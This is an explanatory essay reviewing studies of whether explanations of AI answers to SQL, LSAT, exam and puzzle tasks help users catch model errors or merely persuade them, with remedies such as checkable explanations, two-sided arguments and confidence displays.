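Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable think-aloud recordings from 11 participants, whose satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. When SQL-LLM users said something positive during a task, such as "the query given by the AI is correct", their final answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 38% when they said nothing positive (p = 0.43). For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. The SQL-LLM comparison includes only four people, so it could have missed a moderate link between satisfaction and accuracy. The remarks may also have referred to an intermediate step rather than the final answer.

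Voiced confusion may be a better signal of whether users' answers are right. SQL-LLM users got 31% of tasks right when they voiced confusion and 67% when they didn't. Users who wrote SQL by hand got 57% right when they voiced confusion and 88% when they didn't.

The experiment tested a whole product, including its table suggestions, editable SQL and chat window, so it can't show the effect of any one explanation. It also can't show how often users caught the model's mistakes, because the researchers had no record of the SQL that GPT-4o first wrote. A wrong final answer could mean that a user accepted a faulty query, failed to repair it or broke a correct one. Users' main problem probably wasn't accepting queries too quickly, since they spent longer on tasks they got wrong than on those they got right, and they checked tables or columns on nearly every task.

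### Persuasion and the cost of checking

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why explanations of AI advice often fail to improve decisions. One is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe features of language models that could have this effect, such as a confident tone and structured answers that resemble an expert's.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found evidence of persuasion in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI models, which predate current chat models, were about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review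 or a short written argument.

The explanations did not raise overall accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. For both beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on its mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes for themselves.

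The other account is that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking easy enough. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an explanation might as well answer the question alone or trust the AI.

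Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time, and its explanation highlighted the path it had taken. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line instead of solving the maze. Among 340 participants, these explanations reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the small or medium ones, where they saved less effort. In other experiments, overreliance fell further when the path was easier to check, and it fell when correct answers paid more. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants received $100 regardless of accuracy, so they had little financial reason to check a query twice.

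*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy.

### Two explanations of the same wrong average

The two accounts make different predictions about the shop's faulty average of 90. Suppose the model gives the manager this rationale: "I matched every order to its items so that nothing was left out, then averaged the order values." It sounds careful and mentions the join, but the manager would have to examine the data to find the problem. A checkable explanation might be: "This average uses five rows from three orders. Order 1 appears three times."

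| | Fluent rationale | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If explanations mainly persuade | The manager is more likely to accept both 90 and a correct 70. | The manager is again more likely to accept both. |
| If explanations help by making checks cheaper | The manager is about as likely to accept 90 as without it. | The manager is more likely to reject 90 but no more likely to reject 70. |

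Persuasion lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, while easier checking raises the catch rate without raising the false rejection rate.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects could also combine. A check is worth making if it takes less time than it saves on average:

time saved = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × time lost to an undetected error

Suppose the manager believes that one analysis in five is wrong and that acting on a wrong one would waste an hour. Recalculating the average from the shop's records would certainly expose an error, but it isn't worthwhile if it takes 20 minutes, because it saves only 0.2 × 1 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. Reading the row counts takes two minutes. If doing so exposes half of all errors, it saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the manager should read them.

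Now suppose a fluent rationale convinces the manager that only one analysis in 20 is wrong. Checking the row counts then seems to save only 1.5 minutes, so the manager skips it. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a useful check seem not worth the time.

### Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little chance of checking an answer alone. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and half were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

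The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions. One version showed only the answer. The others added DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they did not show how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

The catch and false rejection rates below, the sensitivity d′, and the criterion c all come from the reported shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. A higher c means people were more willing to accept answers.

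| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 | not applicable |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 72.4% |

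Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgment. Their figures support this only in part. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the one-sided argument accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. But those who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, and those who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

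The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47% for people who saw only the answer and between 41% and 44% for the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations increased false trust by this definition.

The differences in how many errors people caught are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation is only about one standard error. The clearest effect is that people rejected fewer right answers when they saw the trace or the one-sided argument. Those differences, about 14 points each, are roughly two standard errors if we treat the judgments as independent.

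The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that people can like an explanation without judging more accurately. People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, although those who saw it caught the fewest errors. They rated the full trace helpful least often, yet those who saw it tied for the highest accuracy (60.4%) with those who saw the two-sided arguments.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. This suggests that a "Was this helpful?" button would be a poor way to choose explanations for an analysis tool. Feeling helped may not have made people less careful, though, since they rated the trace after giving their verdict and may have called it helpful because they had accepted the answer.

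### Better answers to logic questions, but not to visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit from explanations. They gave ten difficult LSAT questions to 80 university students, in four groups of 20. Everyone saw answers from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. One group also saw the model's explanations, another saw a human expert's explanations, and a third saw the model's stated probability for each option.

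| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice replaced with the right answer | Correct answers overall | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| Model's explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 31.7% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 45.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

Students who were given the model's explanations followed more of its correct advice and recovered from more of its incorrect advice. They were the only group to do better than the model, which was 60% accurate. In this study, higher trust was associated with better answers.

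The 27.5% recovery rate, however, counts only cases where students rejected the wrong answer and also chose the right one. It leaves out students who distrusted the advice but picked another wrong option. Students who saw only the answer rejected 37.5% of the correct advice, so they probably rejected at least that share of the wrong advice. The explanations may therefore have helped students solve the questions more than they helped them notice errors. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the evidence for one of these gains may be stronger than the evidence for the other.

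The results differed for visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model) or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced a different model.

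| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but did not raise confidence. The explanation then raised confidence slightly (p = 0.01), with no further improvement in accuracy.

In another experiment with these puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups, one of them without AI. Those who saw Claude's explanations followed 84% of its right answers but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. These results are consistent with persuasion, but recovery did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.055), and the groups saw different puzzles.

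### Why the results differ

The effort needed to check an explanation can account for much of this. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can compare each claim in an explanation with the text. They have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions to check it. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants would struggle to check at all.

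The content of the explanations matters too. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every answer option, including those it didn't choose. Students could compare the reasons for four options, so the display was closer to Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments than to a defence of a single answer. This may also be why the model's LSAT explanations worked better than those in Bansal and colleagues' study, which covered only the AI's first choice or its top two. But the two studies also used different models, and their baselines differed because Bansal and colleagues always showed the AI's confidence.

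Neither account explains all the results. If explanations only persuaded people, Cohen and colleagues' students would have recovered from fewer wrong LSAT answers, but they recovered from more. If explanations helped only by making answers easy to check, the one-sided arguments in the exam experiment should have had little effect, but people who saw them rejected far fewer right answers. Perhaps those arguments contained enough sound reasoning to reassure people when an answer was right.

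### From exam questions to database queries

A paraphrase that repeats the user's question instead of describing the code is probably the closest equivalent to a one-sided argument. The experiments on exam questions suggest that users may find such a paraphrase helpful without catching more errors.

Unlike with most exam questions, software can also calculate an explanation of a query directly from the code and the data, such as a row count before and after a join. Such an explanation resembles the highlighted path in the maze because it changes when the query is wrong. Checking it takes more knowledge, though, because everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, but the manager has to know that an average order value should count each order once.

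The numbers themselves should not be applied to queries. The AI was wrong on 40% to 50% of the items in the 2026 exam and LSAT experiments, which may have made participants unusually suspicious. Each problem had one correct answer, whereas a question about data may have several. LSAT questions also list other answers that someone who doubts the AI can choose, but a query result such as 90 comes with no alternatives.

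Explanations can also raise confidence and accuracy together. Users of SQLucid were both more confident and more accurate than users of DIY. But participants in Ning and colleagues' experiment preferred DIY-style steps without repairing more queries, so ratings alone can't show whether an explanation improves accuracy.

### Committing to an answer first

One possible remedy is to make people think about the problem before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

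The improvement had drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted fewer correct recommendations, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. So some of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion rather than better judgment. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work the most, so they might do little for a manager who wants a quick number.

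Asking people to commit to their own answer first is a simple way to make them think. Every participant in Cohen and colleagues' three-stage puzzle experiment did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 36% of the time if they had the highest. This pattern is useful only if people are more confident when they are right, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer will often reject good advice.

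For a large table, the manager could only guess the average in advance, and a guess of "somewhere around 80" would make 90 look reasonable. Committing to an answer first should work better on small test data, where the manager can calculate it exactly.

### Showing how sure the model is

People can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, provided that the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options. Students who saw them recovered from 37.5% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the right ones, compared with 16% of each for students who saw Claude's explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant. The probabilities had the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust.

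On LSAT questions, students had about the same overall accuracy whether they saw probabilities or only ChatGPT-5's answer. With probabilities, they answered correctly despite wrong advice somewhat more often, but they also rejected more correct advice. The display gave little warning of errors because ChatGPT-5 had often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The researchers got these probabilities by prompting the model rather than calculating them from its internal scores, and did not adjust them to match its actual accuracy.

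A system could also use the probabilities to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accepting more of the AI's right answers would have added about 11.5 points, while correcting fewer of its wrong ones (about 31% instead of 37.5%) would have subtracted about 2.5. This rule would be risky for queries, because nobody would check the confident mistakes, and a model that routinely joins the items table may be as confident in an answer of 90 as in one of 70.

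Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching people which kinds of task a model tends to get wrong helped them predict its failures but did not improve the accuracy of people and model together. They point out that someone may rightly distrust an answer and still be unable to produce a better one. The patterns can also become less useful as models improve. On one set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem accounted for 38% of GPT-3.5's errors. For GPT-4o, a newer model released in 2024, only one type met the same threshold, and it accounted for 11%.

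### Giving reasons against the answer

Another remedy is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides caught 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 46% for people who saw no explanation and 42% for people who saw only the case in favour. They rejected 32% of the right answers, fewer than people who saw no explanation (40%) but more than people who saw only the case in favour (26%). They also rated the two-sided explanation helpful less often than the one-sided explanation.

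Bansal and colleagues had tried similar designs earlier. One always highlighted evidence for the AI's top two answers. Another, adaptive explanation, added evidence for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Adaptive explanation made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure but did not significantly improve their final accuracy, perhaps because doubting an answer was not enough to help them find the right one.

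Participants disliked only some displays of counterevidence. For beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when they saw adaptive explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence. But fewer participants found the explanations themselves useful when these always covered both answers.

An objection to a query's result is useful only if it identifies a real problem. "The join may count some orders more than once" would point the manager to the error that produced the 90. But a model asked to criticise every query will also generate objections to correct ones. One might be that a correct average of 70 is "sensitive to large orders". That is true but no reason to reject the average, and a manager who can't judge the objection might reject the result anyway.

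The interface can test some objections before showing them. If the model flags a join that may repeat orders, the interface can count the rows and show that five rows came from three orders. The manager can then judge a fact instead of deciding which side of an argument sounds more convincing. If the count shows three rows from three orders, the interface can drop the objection.
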